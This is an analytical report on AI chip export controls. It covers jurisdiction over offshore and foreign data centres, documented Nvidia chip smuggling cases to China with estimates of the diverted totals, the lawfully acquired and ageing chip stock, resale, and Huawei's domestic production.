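A data centre in space is still subject to national law. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 gives jurisdiction over a satellite to the state that registers it, and makes states responsible for supervising what their companies do in orbit. US export rules do not treat launching an item into space as an export, so an American company can launch chips from Florida without an export licence, but it remains subject to US government orders. A company would be harder to regulate if it registered its satellites in a state with no interest in supervising them. Early projects were tiny compared with data centres on the ground. Chinese organisations launched twelve computing satellites in May 2025, and Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a satellite carrying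 one H100 that November.

A coastal state's law applies within 12 nautical miles of its shore, and a ship on the high seas falls under the law of the state whose flag it flies. A Chinese company has put computing equipment on the seabed off Hainan, well within China's jurisdiction. Ships and satellites also depend on companies on land for chips, spare parts and network links.

### One site with an outside hold and one without

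Data from Richardson and colleagues give some idea of how often an outside government can influence a data centre through its operator. In 26 countries, all the recorded investment by American and Chinese operators was American, and in eight it was all Chinese. Those eight were mostly in Africa and South Asia, and included Ghana, Zambia, Senegal and Bangladesh. Operators from other foreign countries accounted for almost none of the investment, so nearly all the rest involved domestic operators or projects with no known operator. Even these sites, if they use Nvidia chips, depend on a supplier that must obey US export law.

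The case of Speedmatrix shows how foreign restrictions can affect a company that runs chips in a lightly regulated country. Speedmatrix is a Malaysian company operating in Malaysia, where no law required it or its landlords to report on its customers. On 24 November 2026, the United States added it to the Entity List, along with Megaspeed and five related companies. Malaysia's trade ministry then arranged for data-centre operators to be told not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. By 3 December, DayOne, a large Singapore-based operator that began as the foreign arm of a Chinese company, had ended its dealings with Speedmatrix, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026).

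American officials could not have cut the power in Johor themselves, but their decision led to Speedmatrix losing a landlord in only nine days. Learning who was using the chips took far longer. Megaspeed's contracts with Alibaba's subsidiary go back to 2024, and much of what the public knows about them comes from journalists who obtained the records. For about two years, Speedmatrix's chips therefore met only one of the two conditions of coverage, because the United States could act against the company but did not know enough to do so. The loss of a landlord also leaves the chips with their owner, who might sell or move them.

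Alibaba Cloud's own data centres in Malaysia are an example of sites without such a hold. The company opened two in Johor in June 2026 and a third in November, bringing its Malaysian total to six. ServerNews' *Alibaba запустила шестой ЦОД в Малайзии* (2026), a Russian report, says that the company is counting on replacing foreign AI chips. If one of these sites held 20,000 Chinese-made chips, each half as fast as an H100, it would have 10,000 H100-equivalents. The number of chips and their speed are invented for this example.

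The US government could not instruct the operator or withhold the next shipment of chips. It might claim that the chips fell under US export law because their makers used American technology, and it could threaten Alibaba's access to American investors. Neither would stop a computation in Johor. Malaysia could cut off the electricity, though it has no general right to know who the tenants are. China could order Alibaba to name a customer and close that customer's account.

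None of the 10,000 H100-equivalents is covered if the aim is to slow China. But all of them could be covered through the Chinese government if the aim is to stop a criminal group that Beijing also wants to stop, although few American lists of trusted partners would include Beijing.

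## How chips are diverted and how many get through

Diverted chips go to a buyer or country that nobody declared, so sales records place them in the wrong country. An assessor may also count them as covered by the rules, although the officials who approved the sale can no longer reach them. By contrast, the Chinese-made chips in Alibaba's Malaysian data centres and the American chips that Chinese companies lawfully rent abroad stay where they were installed.

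Court records describe some schemes in detail, but only those that investigators found. Estimating the whole trade means working out how many chips reached China in those cases, then allowing for undetected ones.

### The common pattern

Most known schemes work in roughly the same way. A Chinese customer pays an intermediary company in another country to order the chips from a server maker or dealer. The intermediary declares that it or a local customer will use them. The chips go to the declared country or a transit country, and someone then sends them on to China under false paperwork.

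Every step before the last can look like ordinary trade. The first sale may take place inside the United States and so need no export licence. In the Texas case described below, the server maker Lenovo told The Wire China that it had made a standard domestic sale to a customer that falsified its identity and paperwork. The seller's staff may also take part in the diversion, as prosecutors allege in the largest case so far.

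### The main cases

In March 2026, American prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to divert a US manufacturer's AI servers to China. The indictment does not name the manufacturer, but *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) identifies it as Super Micro. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. Many went from the United States to Taiwan, then to South-East Asia and on to China. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth reached China this way between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

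The $2.5 billion is the value of everything the intermediary bought, though news reports usually give it as the amount smuggled. *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), a brief from the think tank FDD, gives $150 million for the same weeks as the smaller figure, but the prosecutors' own figure is safer to use.

Prosecutors expanded the case on 8 December 2026, charging a Chinese electronics executive and alleging that some of the servers were for Megaspeed, the blacklisted Singapore company, and its customers (Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment*, 2026). The executive allegedly paid for servers and helped arrange their shipment to China. He and one of the original defendants are fugitives, and a Super Micro co-founder is awaiting trial (Scribner, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia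 chip smuggling scheme*, 2026). The co-founder has pleaded not guilty. The other original defendant, a broker, signed a plea agreement in September (Farrell, *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*, 2026).

The Texas case has gone further in court. In December 2025 the Department of Justice announced, in *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, that a Houston businessman and his company had pleaded guilty. They and others had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Two other men face charges, and according to The Wire China both have pleaded not guilty. The first shipment went through Singapore to Hong Kong, and some later ones went to Canada.

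Two other American cases are smaller or involve chips that never left the country. Bloomberg Law's *US Accuses Four of Smuggling Advanced Nvidia Chips to China* (2025) reports that prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 with sending hundreds of Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia, using a fake property business in Florida as a front. In Georgia, prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 over an order for 750 servers, worth about $170 million, in the name of a Thai company. The servers were allegedly meant for China, but the sale fell through. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged with conspiring to smuggle artificial*, the server maker had noticed that nobody from the Thai company was copied into an email about the compliance review, and the chip maker could not verify the end user.

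Singapore has mostly treated diversion as fraud against the sellers, since breaking US export law is not in itself a crime there. In February 2025 it charged three men with deceiving server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The government valued the servers at about $390 million and said they had gone on to Malaysia, but did not know whether they had stayed there. In November 2026 Singapore charged a Chinese national over the purchase of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes as charges brought*. Malaysia was meanwhile investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary had re-exported hardware it had imported.

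Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's airport on 5 June 2026 (The Next Web, *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export*, 2026). The servers, declared as computer components, had arrived from one Asian country and were bound for another, but the customs department named neither.

The US began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to a joint statement by the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department on 17 November. Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company. The Department of Justice then took over a criminal investigation. Megaspeed has not been charged. It says it takes its export-control duties seriously and has hired a law firm to count all its chips. Singapore's police investigated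 separately and in February 2026 found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

| Case | Alleged or known route | Amount | Status on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, March and December 2026 | US, Taiwan, South-East Asia, China | $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million allegedly diverted in a few weeks | One plea agreement, one defendant awaiting trial, two fugitives |
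| Texas, December 2025 | US to Hong Kong through Singapore; later shipments to Canada | At least $160 million exported or attempted | One man and his company pleaded guilty; two other men charged |
| Florida, November 2025 | US, Malaysia, China | Hundreds of chips | Four charged |
| Georgia, March 2026 | US, Thailand, China (planned) | 750 servers for $170 million, not delivered | Three charged |
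| Singapore, February 2025 | Singapore, Malaysia, then unknown | $390 million | Three charged with fraud |
| Singapore, November 2026 | Not known | 917 servers | One charged |
| Kuala Lumpur airport, June 2026 | Between two unnamed Asian countries | 72 servers, $13 million | Under investigation |
| Megaspeed | Singapore, Malaysia, then disputed | Not known | US criminal investigation; company not charged |

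Megaspeed reportedly bought more than $4.8 billion in Nvidia chips over two years. The table omits this figure because only chips that left for China would count as diverted, and at least some seem to have stayed in Malaysia, where they served Alibaba. The company's promised inventory could help to establish what share went to China.

### From dollars to chips

Prosecutors usually report the value of the chips rather than the number, so estimating the number requires a price per chip. The Texas court papers include two orders for baseboards, the circuit boards that hold eight chips each. One order was $10.8 million for 60 boards of H100s, or $22,500 a chip. The other was $55.6 million for 300 boards, or about $23,200 a chip. A complete server costs more because it also contains ordinary processors, memory and networking. The Georgia order comes to about $227,000 a server, or $28,300 a chip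 if each server held eight.

At the Georgia price, the $510 million of servers in the New York case would contain

510,000,000 ÷ 28,300 ≈ 18,000 chips.

If these were H100s or H200s, they would be 18,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.09% of the roughly 20 million in the world at the end of 2025. All $2.5 billion of purchases would come to about 88,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.44%.

Which chips the servers held affects the estimated number of chips much more than the estimated computing power. Megaspeed's deals with Alibaba imply a price of about $48,000 for each newer Blackwell chip, and ByteDance's plan in Malaysia implies $69,000. At those prices, $510 million would buy only 7,400 to 10,600 chips. But a B200, which is a Blackwell chip, counts as about 2.3 H100s, so the total would be 17,000 to 24,000 H100-equivalents.

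The same $510 million in chips would add 1.6% to the 1.16 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies officially held at the end of 2025, and the full $2.5 billion would add 7.6%. These percentages are more useful than the share of the world total for judging how far diversion weakens controls on China. They also show that a few large schemes matter more than many small ones, since the 72 servers seized in Kuala Lumpur would have held fewer than 600 chips at eight per server.

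### What the cases add up to

The headline values of the New York, Texas, Georgia and $390 million Singapore cases, plus the Malaysian seizure, total about $3.2 billion, or about 114,000 H100-equivalents at $28,300 each. This total includes chips that are not known to have reached China. The Georgia servers were never delivered, Malaysian officers stopped 72 servers, and the $390 million of servers were last reported in Malaysia. The Texas figure includes attempted exports, and American authorities seized more than $50 million in chips and cash.

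A stricter count would include only chips that court records place in China or Hong Kong. The New York case contributes 18,000 H100-equivalents, if prosecutors prove their case. The first Texas shipment, which reached Hong Kong, adds 480. That makes about 18,500, a sixth of the headline total.

The strict count is a minimum because it omits schemes that investigators missed. It also omits schemes they know about but cannot prosecute, perhaps because the suspects are in China or another government holds the evidence. In the New York case, the $510 million covers only a few weeks of a scheme that allegedly ran for two years. But if the defendants are acquitted, the strict count will fall to almost nothing until there is other evidence to support a higher one.

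Adding up the cases also risks counting servers twice. The December 2026 indictment extends the March one, so its servers may already be included in the earlier $2.5 billion. Singapore's inquiries could concern some of the same equipment as the American ones.

Inspections are a less reliable source than court records on whether chips have been diverted. The March indictment alleges that the defendants sent servers to China and displayed thousands of non-working replicas in their place to deceive the manufacturer's auditors and Commerce Department inspectors. A passed inspection is therefore weak evidence against diversion unless the inspectors tested the machines. Location checks, in which a chip reports where it is, could help if governments required them.

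### Why more cases may not mean more smuggling

According to the joint statement on Megaspeed, 17 people had been charged in six investigations since President Trump returned to office in January 2025, over chips worth billions of dollars. Smuggling may have surged, but the number of cases also rises when investigators look harder.

Suppose smugglers divert 100,000 chips in one year and investigators find 10% of them. The next year smugglers divert 80,000, but investigators find 25%. The number of chips found would rise from 10,000 to 20,000, so smuggling would seem to have doubled when it had fallen by a fifth.

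The evidence on enforcement in the United States is mixed. The Department of Justice and the Commerce Department report an eighteen-fold increase in export-control penalties over the Biden administration, but The Wire China reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security has steadily lost staff since the start of 2025. Enforcement also depends partly on chance tips. One about pallets in a New Jersey warehouse led agents to chips from the Texas scheme, and Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, argues that paying informants would produce more of them.

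Investigations can also stall. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that this happened to the Commerce Department's investigation of Megaspeed. Eight days later, Commerce and the Department of Justice issued a statement to correct what they called inaccurate reporting, but did not specify which reports they meant. According to the departments, the inquiry moved from Commerce to Justice. Whichever account is right, more than a year passed between the inspection of Megaspeed and the first charges linked to it. The cases counted in 2026 therefore mostly involve smuggling in 2024 and 2025, and the Georgia charges concern a plan from 2023.

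### Estimates of the whole trade

The first detailed study, IAPS's *AI chip smuggling into China*, found that diversion was already happening "to a limited extent" and might grow. Later estimates are much higher.

In a working paper for the American think tank CNAS (2025), Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They extrapolated from known cases using a probabilistic model, which combines ranges of likely values for each uncertain quantity. At the median estimate, smuggled chips would have provided about 10% of the computing power for training that China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%.

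The figure of 660,000 H100-equivalents already added to China's holdings comes from Isabel Juniewicz's *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026). She found evidence of nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents in indictments and investigative reporting through 2025, then allowed for undetected smuggling. Her median estimate of the total is 3.3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 1.5% to 8%.

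The documented figure is much larger than the strict count of 18,500 because it draws on journalists' findings and includes missing chips that nobody has traced to China. It is slightly higher than the range's lower bound of 290,000, presumably because some of the evidence could be wrong.

The estimated total depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. If the true total is 660,000, investigators and journalists have found about 45% of it (300,000 ÷ 660,000). If it is 1.6 million, they have found about 19%. An estimate near the bottom of the range is reasonable if most large schemes eventually come to light, but a higher one is reasonable if the known cases mostly involve careless smugglers.

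| Estimate | Period | Range | Median | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips | 140,000 chips | Extrapolation from known cases |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents | 660,000 H100-equivalents | Documented evidence plus an allowance for undetected smuggling |

The two medians are compatible because one covers a single year and the other covers several. If all 140,000 chips in the CNAS median had been H100s, 520,000 H100-equivalents would remain for the other years, mostly 2025. Such a steep increase is plausible because smugglers had begun moving Blackwell chips, each equivalent to more than two H100s, and the United States tightened its controls on China in April 2025. Ars Technica's *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* (2025) describes a flourishing black market that summer.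 At the Georgia price, $1 billion would buy about 35,000 H100s.

Trade statistics offer a partial check that does not depend on detecting individual smuggling schemes. Chinese and Malaysian records of their server trade in 2024–25 differ by $3.2 billion. If that gap consisted entirely of AI servers, it would amount to about 113,000 H100-equivalents, or 17% of Epoch AI's median estimate. Some may have been ordinary servers, and the gap would not include goods hidden from both countries' customs. Still, it suggests that the true figure is well above what prosecutors have so far alleged in court.

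Subtracting known chips from total sales would not work as a check on smuggling estimates. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 the group corrected an error in how it handled Oracle's chips, which had inflated the world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents. That error was larger than the median estimate of all smuggled chips.

Neither estimate covers 2026. The chips smuggled by the end of 2025 are probably still in use, so 660,000 is a reasonable central estimate of the minimum. If smugglers also took 3.3% of the roughly 30 million H100-equivalents added worldwide in 2026, the total would be about 1.65 million. But they may well have taken a smaller share that year, because Chinese companies can now apply to buy H200s legally. The American government announced that change on the same day as the Texas case, which involved many H200s. If smuggling fell for this reason, China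 would not have less computing power.

### Nvidia's denials

Nvidia long rejected reports of large-scale smuggling. FDD quotes the company as calling some of them "tall tales" and saying there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Nvidia told The Wire China that building data centres from smuggled products made no technical or economic sense, because data centres are complex systems and the company does not support or repair restricted products.

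Nvidia's position has since changed. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). This was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, and the December indictment does not accuse the company of involvement. He also said that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably happened several customers down the supply chain.

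That explanation fits the known cases, in which Nvidia's direct customer was usually a server maker. It also means that Nvidia's failure to find diversion was not strong evidence that none occurred, since the company could see little of what happened after the first sale. Still, the Georgia case suggests that a chip maker can learn a lot when it tries to verify an end user.

Nvidia's point about repairs applies more to the largest clusters. Lennart Heim, an independent analyst, told The Wire China that schemes like the Texas one are unlikely to supply the hundreds of thousands of chips needed for frontier development, but could supply smaller clusters to research institutes or military users. The alleged New York shipments were larger. Some 18,000 H100s would be enough for a training run at the lower end of Barnett's range of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if they all went to one site, which the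 indictment does not establish. Reuters has also reported that an American official alleged that the Chinese developer DeepSeek may have trained a model on Blackwell chips.

### When one hub closes

Closing a smuggling hub in one country may not reduce the number of chips that get through if smugglers move to another country. There is fairly good evidence that they try to move, but little on how often they succeed.

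Within months of American agents detaining a shipment in Atlanta in February 2025, the Texas group turned to warehouses around New York and a route through Canada. In the New York case, the server maker suspended dealings with Megaspeed in about February 2025, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), which draws on the indictment and the Associated Press. Prosecutors allege that the Super Micro co-founder then arranged for a Japanese company to order more than 1,000 servers when the real buyer was Megaspeed.

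It is harder to establish whether the trade has moved between countries. The known cases involve Thailand in 2023, Singapore and Malaysia in 2024, and Japan and Canada in 2025. The trade may have shifted from one hub to the next, or separate groups may have used different routes at the same time. Grunewald believes that many of those involved are opportunists, such as trading companies that discover how profitable it is to resell chips.

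Malaysia's July 2025 permit requirement should be the best test. Smugglers were apparently still using Kuala Lumpur's airport eleven months later, so the permits had not closed the route completely, but one seizure cannot show whether traffic had fallen. The $3.2 billion gap in the trade statistics cannot show this either, because it combines the periods before and after the change. Monthly figures for Malaysia and its neighbours would be more informative, especially if they showed the gap narrowing in Malaysia while similar gaps opened elsewhere.

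The November 2026 American licence requirement for five hub countries makes it harder to declare them as a destination, but it does not cover Japan or Canada. A smuggler could respond by setting up an intermediary in a country where the seller needs no licence. Signs of this could include large orders from newly formed companies there, or imports well beyond what the country's data centres could house.

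Moving a route still takes smugglers effort and carries risk. A new intermediary has to convince the seller's compliance staff, and the Georgia group failed with two Thai companies. Shipments may also be lost on the way. An assessor can allow for displacement by multiplying the fall in diversion through the targeted hub by the share that did not move elsewhere. Suppose 100,000 smuggled chips a year pass through one hub, and a crackdown cuts this to 20,000. Total diversion falls by 40,000 chips if half of the missing 80,000 move to other countries, but by only 8,000 if 90% do. Nobody appears to have measured this share for AI chips, so assuming no displacement will probably make a crackdown look more effective than it was.

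## Chips installed before the rules applied

Crackdowns on smuggling affect chips that have not yet crossed a border. Millions of others are already in data centres, bought when US law required no licence or when the government was not enforcing the requirement. Export licences apply to shipments, so a later licence requirement does not remove chips that have already been delivered. Anyone assessing coverage has to estimate how many of these chips still work and check whether any newer rule affects their owners.

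### Chips that China bought lawfully

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the ChinaTalk newsletter, counts the foreign chips that Chinese buyers acquired legally. Most of its figures come from Epoch AI's sales data.

| Chip | Main sales period in China | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | Until October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| AMD MI250X | Until October 2022 | 3,000 | 600 |
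| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | February 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI308X | Until April 2025 | 32,500 | 21,500 |

The total is about 463,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence range of 395,000 to 570,000. That was 2.3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, but 40% of what Chinese companies officially held. The 40% figure is more relevant to judging how far controls slow China.

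The H20, the last chip Nvidia designed to fit under the limits, accounts for three-quarters of the chips in the table but only about half of the computing power, because it has about 15% of the H100's speed. But its memory is unusually fast, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at running finished models. H100-equivalents therefore understate its value to a company with a popular chatbot.

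Two of the entries look doubtful. The A100 went on sale in June 2020, but Epoch AI's data begin in 2022, so the count may leave out the first year and a half. Nvidia's revenue also suggests an undercount. Its $11.3 billion of compute sales in the year to January 2023 equals about 930,000 A100s at $12,200 each. The 198,000 in the table is 21% of that, which is believable for one year of China's purchases but looks low for more than two years.

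The MI308X figure is probably too high. It implies that each chip equals 0.66 of an H100, but a chip below the 4,800 TPP limit can equal at most 0.30. Epoch AI is also unsure whether AMD ever shipped the chip in volume. Correcting the speed alone would take about 12,000 H100-equivalents off the total, which is well within the margin of error.

Buyers may also stock up before a restriction takes effect. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter when the US government stopped the sales. At Epoch AI's average price of $11,400, that is about 400,000 chips, or more than a quarter of all the H20s China bought.

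### Chips sent to third countries

No one has published a count of the chips that reached third countries without a licence. The nearest figure for Chinese use is ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese companies could rent about 1.03 million H100-equivalents abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk started from known clusters, mostly in South-East Asia, and added an allowance for undiscovered ones. The estimate also includes data centres in the United States, where no export took place. It probably overlaps with the chips that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies bought without licences, so adding the two together would probably count some chips twice.

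For rules aimed at criminal groups or a runaway AI system, the relevant stock of chips is much larger, because it includes chips that aren't rented to Chinese tenants. Countries other than the United States and China have about 18% of the world's AI computing power, or 9 million H100-equivalents out of 50 million. Most of it probably arrived without a licence, but 9 million is an upper limit on the unlicensed stock, because exporters needed licences for some destinations, including the Gulf states. Any H200s that go to China under the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 policy should also be counted separately, because they arrive with licence conditions.

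### What wears the stock down

Epoch AI estimates that an AI chip typically lasts three to six years. By December 2026, an A100 from the first deliveries would be over six years old, and one that reached China just before the October 2022 controls would be a little over four. Neither Epoch AI's sales data nor ChinaTalk's count excludes chips that have failed or gone out of use.

The best measurements of reliability cover errors rather than permanent failures. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) uses two and a half years of records from Delta, a supercomputer with A40, A100 and H100 chips. The average time between errors was more than 30 times as long for memory as for the rest of the chip's hardware. The least reliable component was a small built-in processor that manages the chip. Some errors did no harm because the hardware detected them and tried again,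 so these records do not give an annual rate of permanent failure.

The study also projected that larger systems would need 5–20% spare capacity to absorb failures. An owner who can't buy replacements has to take the spares from the existing stock. Out of 10,000 A100s, that would leave a working cluster of about 8,300 to 9,500.

Electricity costs are a fairly weak reason to retire old chips. An A100 draws 400 watts and an H100 draws 700, according to Epoch AI. Matching one H100's performance with A100s takes about 1,270 watts. But running an A100 for a year costs only about $560, assuming 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and doubling the chip's power to allow for cooling and other equipment. Its owner paid $10,000 or more for it and, in China, cannot freely buy anything better.

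By contrast, an American company short of grid capacity could use the 80 megawatts that 100,000 A100s need to run 40,000 B200s, with almost three times the total computing power. American owners will therefore probably retire A100s sooner than Chinese owners, and estimates of China's remaining stock could be too low if they rely on service lives observed in American data centres.

Spare parts are harder to get once controls apply. A replacement A100 is also a controlled chip, so sending one to China needs a licence. According to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how well engineers outside Nvidia can repair the company's hardware. Software support for older chips also ends eventually, though owners can usually keep using the last version that works.

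Owners may have enough idle chips to hide these losses for a while. In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino assumes that only 10–30% of China's installed chips are operating at any given moment, a figure he calls contested. If it is roughly right, a company could lose many chips before it had to reduce its workload.

### A cohort of 100,000 A100s

Suppose a Chinese company had 100,000 working A100s at the end of 2022. In H100-equivalents, they came to

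100,000 × (4,990 ÷ 15,800) ≈ 31,600.

If 10% of the remaining chips fail each year, about 65,600 of the 100,000 (100,000 × 0.9⁴) would still work after four years. This assumed rate gives a median chip life of 6.6 years, slightly above Epoch AI's range. That seems reasonable for an owner who cannot easily replace the chips. A 20% rate would give a median life of 3.1 years.

The comparison also needs a world total for 2022, which can be estimated from Emberson's average growth of 3.3-fold a year. Working backwards from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 gives about 560,000 at the end of 2022. As a rough check, Nvidia's sales for 2022 would have bought 750,000 to 1.1 million A100s, or 240,000 to 360,000 H100-equivalents. Older chips and those of other makers could plausibly account for the rest.

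| | End of 2022 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Working A100s | 100,000 | 65,600 |
| H100-equivalents | 31,600 | 20,700 |
| World total in H100-equivalents | 560,000 | 50 million |
| Cohort's share of the world total | 5.6% | 0.04% |

The share fell by a factor of about 135, almost entirely because the world total grew. If no chips had failed, the share would still have dropped to 0.06%. The assumed failure rate matters more for the absolute amount, which would be 25,700 H100-equivalents at 5% a year and 12,900 at 20%.

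China actually bought about twice as many A100s before the controls as this cohort contains. Applying the 10% rate to all the lawful sales in the table, with about four years of losses for the A100 and two for the H20, leaves roughly 350,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026, or 0.7% of the world total.

A falling share is good news for anyone who wants to keep a rival from matching the leading developers, who now have far more chips. But it does little to constrain an actor who needs only a fixed amount of computing power. If the 65,600 surviving A100s were in one cluster and ran at 40% of their peak speed for 100 days, they would perform about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, seven times the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

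Better algorithms make the old chips more useful for reaching a fixed level of capability. At the low end of Barnett's range, the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year, or 81 over four years. The company would have lost about a third of its chips but could do about 53 times as much towards the same goal (0.656 × 81). An assessor who discounted the cohort in line with its share of the world total would seriously underestimate what it could do.

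### How later rules treat chips already running

Continuing to run an installed chip is not an export, a re-export or a transfer, so the US government has had to influence owners of existing chips indirectly.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's first attempt in 2026 to deal with chips already installed mostly left them alone. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued in May, let "bona fide" operators continue for the time being to use, store, service and dispose of their chips. It offered sellers no similar relief, and it referred companies to the procedure for reporting their own violations. The legal risk therefore fell mainly on whoever had sold the chips.

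In May 2025 the Bureau announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that this announcement was itself a rule and could not formally take effect until the Bureau had submitted it to Congress (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). The office cannot force the Bureau to enforce anything, so the decision probably had little practical effect, but it added to the confusion over what the law had required of sellers during that year.

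The November 2026 rule goes further by setting a licence deadline of 17 February 2027 for data centres that were already serving large Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives no such grace period to sites that take on their first large Chinese customer later. According to Morrison Foerster, some shipments already in transit received a separate 30-day grace period, so a few more chips may have been added to the existing stock without a licence.

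The penalty for missing the deadline is a restriction on future exports, which is weakest just after a large purchase. An operator with ageing A100s will soon want replacements, while one that filled its building with B200s in the summer of 2026 might manage without new chips for three years or more.

The legality of earlier deployments remains disputed. The Bureau of Industry and Security presents the November rule as a way to stop companies circumventing existing restrictions, and in the rule it calls the new control a "logical extension" of older ones. Companies that only rented out chips can cite the Bureau's 2009 and 2014 advice on cloud computing in their defence, but that advice does not help a Chinese subsidiary that bought the chips itself.

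Whether the original export was lawful affects future risks as well as past penalties. An operator that ignores the February deadline mainly risks its future supply if the export was lawful. If it was unlawful, the chips would be harder to sell, because anyone who later buys them knowing this may be breaking US law too.

### Second-hand chips

When operators upgrade, they can sell their old servers. Sales databases record only the first sale, so they still list the chips under the original owner. A resale does not change the world total, so an assessor who finds 5,000 used A100s in Brazil should add them to Brazil's count and subtract them from wherever they came from.

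Resale can bring an old chip under a rule that did not previously affect it. Under the November rule, a Malaysian operator may keep running A100s it bought in 2023, but it needs a US licence to sell them to another company in Malaysia, unless the buyer has an American parent. In Germany, the same sale would need no US licence if the buyer had no Chinese parent and the seller knew of no prohibited use.

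One Chinese company is probably free to sell used H20s to another, because the chip's total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368 is below the published limits and the letter that restricted H20s binds only Nvidia. Selling used A100s within China should legally require a licence, but American officials have little chance of learning about the sale.

Large owners may also sell their chips to many small buyers, which makes the chips harder to trace. A cloud company that replaces 20,000 A100s could sell them in lots of 500 to 40 buyers, none of them large enough to attract attention. If the buyers used the chips themselves, there would be no rental records either.

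There seems to be no public count of this trade, but its potential size is growing. Nvidia had sold about 4 million H100s and H200s outside China by October 2025. The oldest have already reached the low end of their expected service life, and most of the rest will by 2028. If 5% went to buyers whom no authority could identify or cut off, those buyers would have 200,000 H100-equivalents, about three times the computing power of all the A100s that ChinaTalk counted as sold to China before October 2022.

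## China's own supply of chips and its own rules

China can replace some of its ageing foreign chips with domestic ones, and US export licences have little effect on who gets the domestic chips. The Chinese government still has authority over them. Anyone assessing a compute governance regime therefore has to estimate how much computing power China has, work out what Chinese officials can learn and stop, and decide whether their authority counts for the regime's purpose.

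### Huawei's output in 2026

Huawei is China's largest designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would equal about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. Even at the extremes of the confidence intervals, Huawei's share is only 6%.

The estimate comes from adding up the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) Huawei can obtain. HBM chips are stacked next to the processor, which lets them supply data much faster than ordinary memory. Huawei does not have enough HBM, so it designed one of its 2026 chips, the 950PR, to work without it.

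| Chip | Probable source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, cheaper memory that China can make | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | HBM stockpiled from Samsung, or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The last column multiplies the number of chips by their speed relative to an H100, which is about 0.5 for both versions of the 950 and 0.79 for the older 910C. About 500,000 of the 880,000 H100-equivalents use memory that China can make. The other 380,000 depend on smuggling or on a foreign stockpile that Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026.

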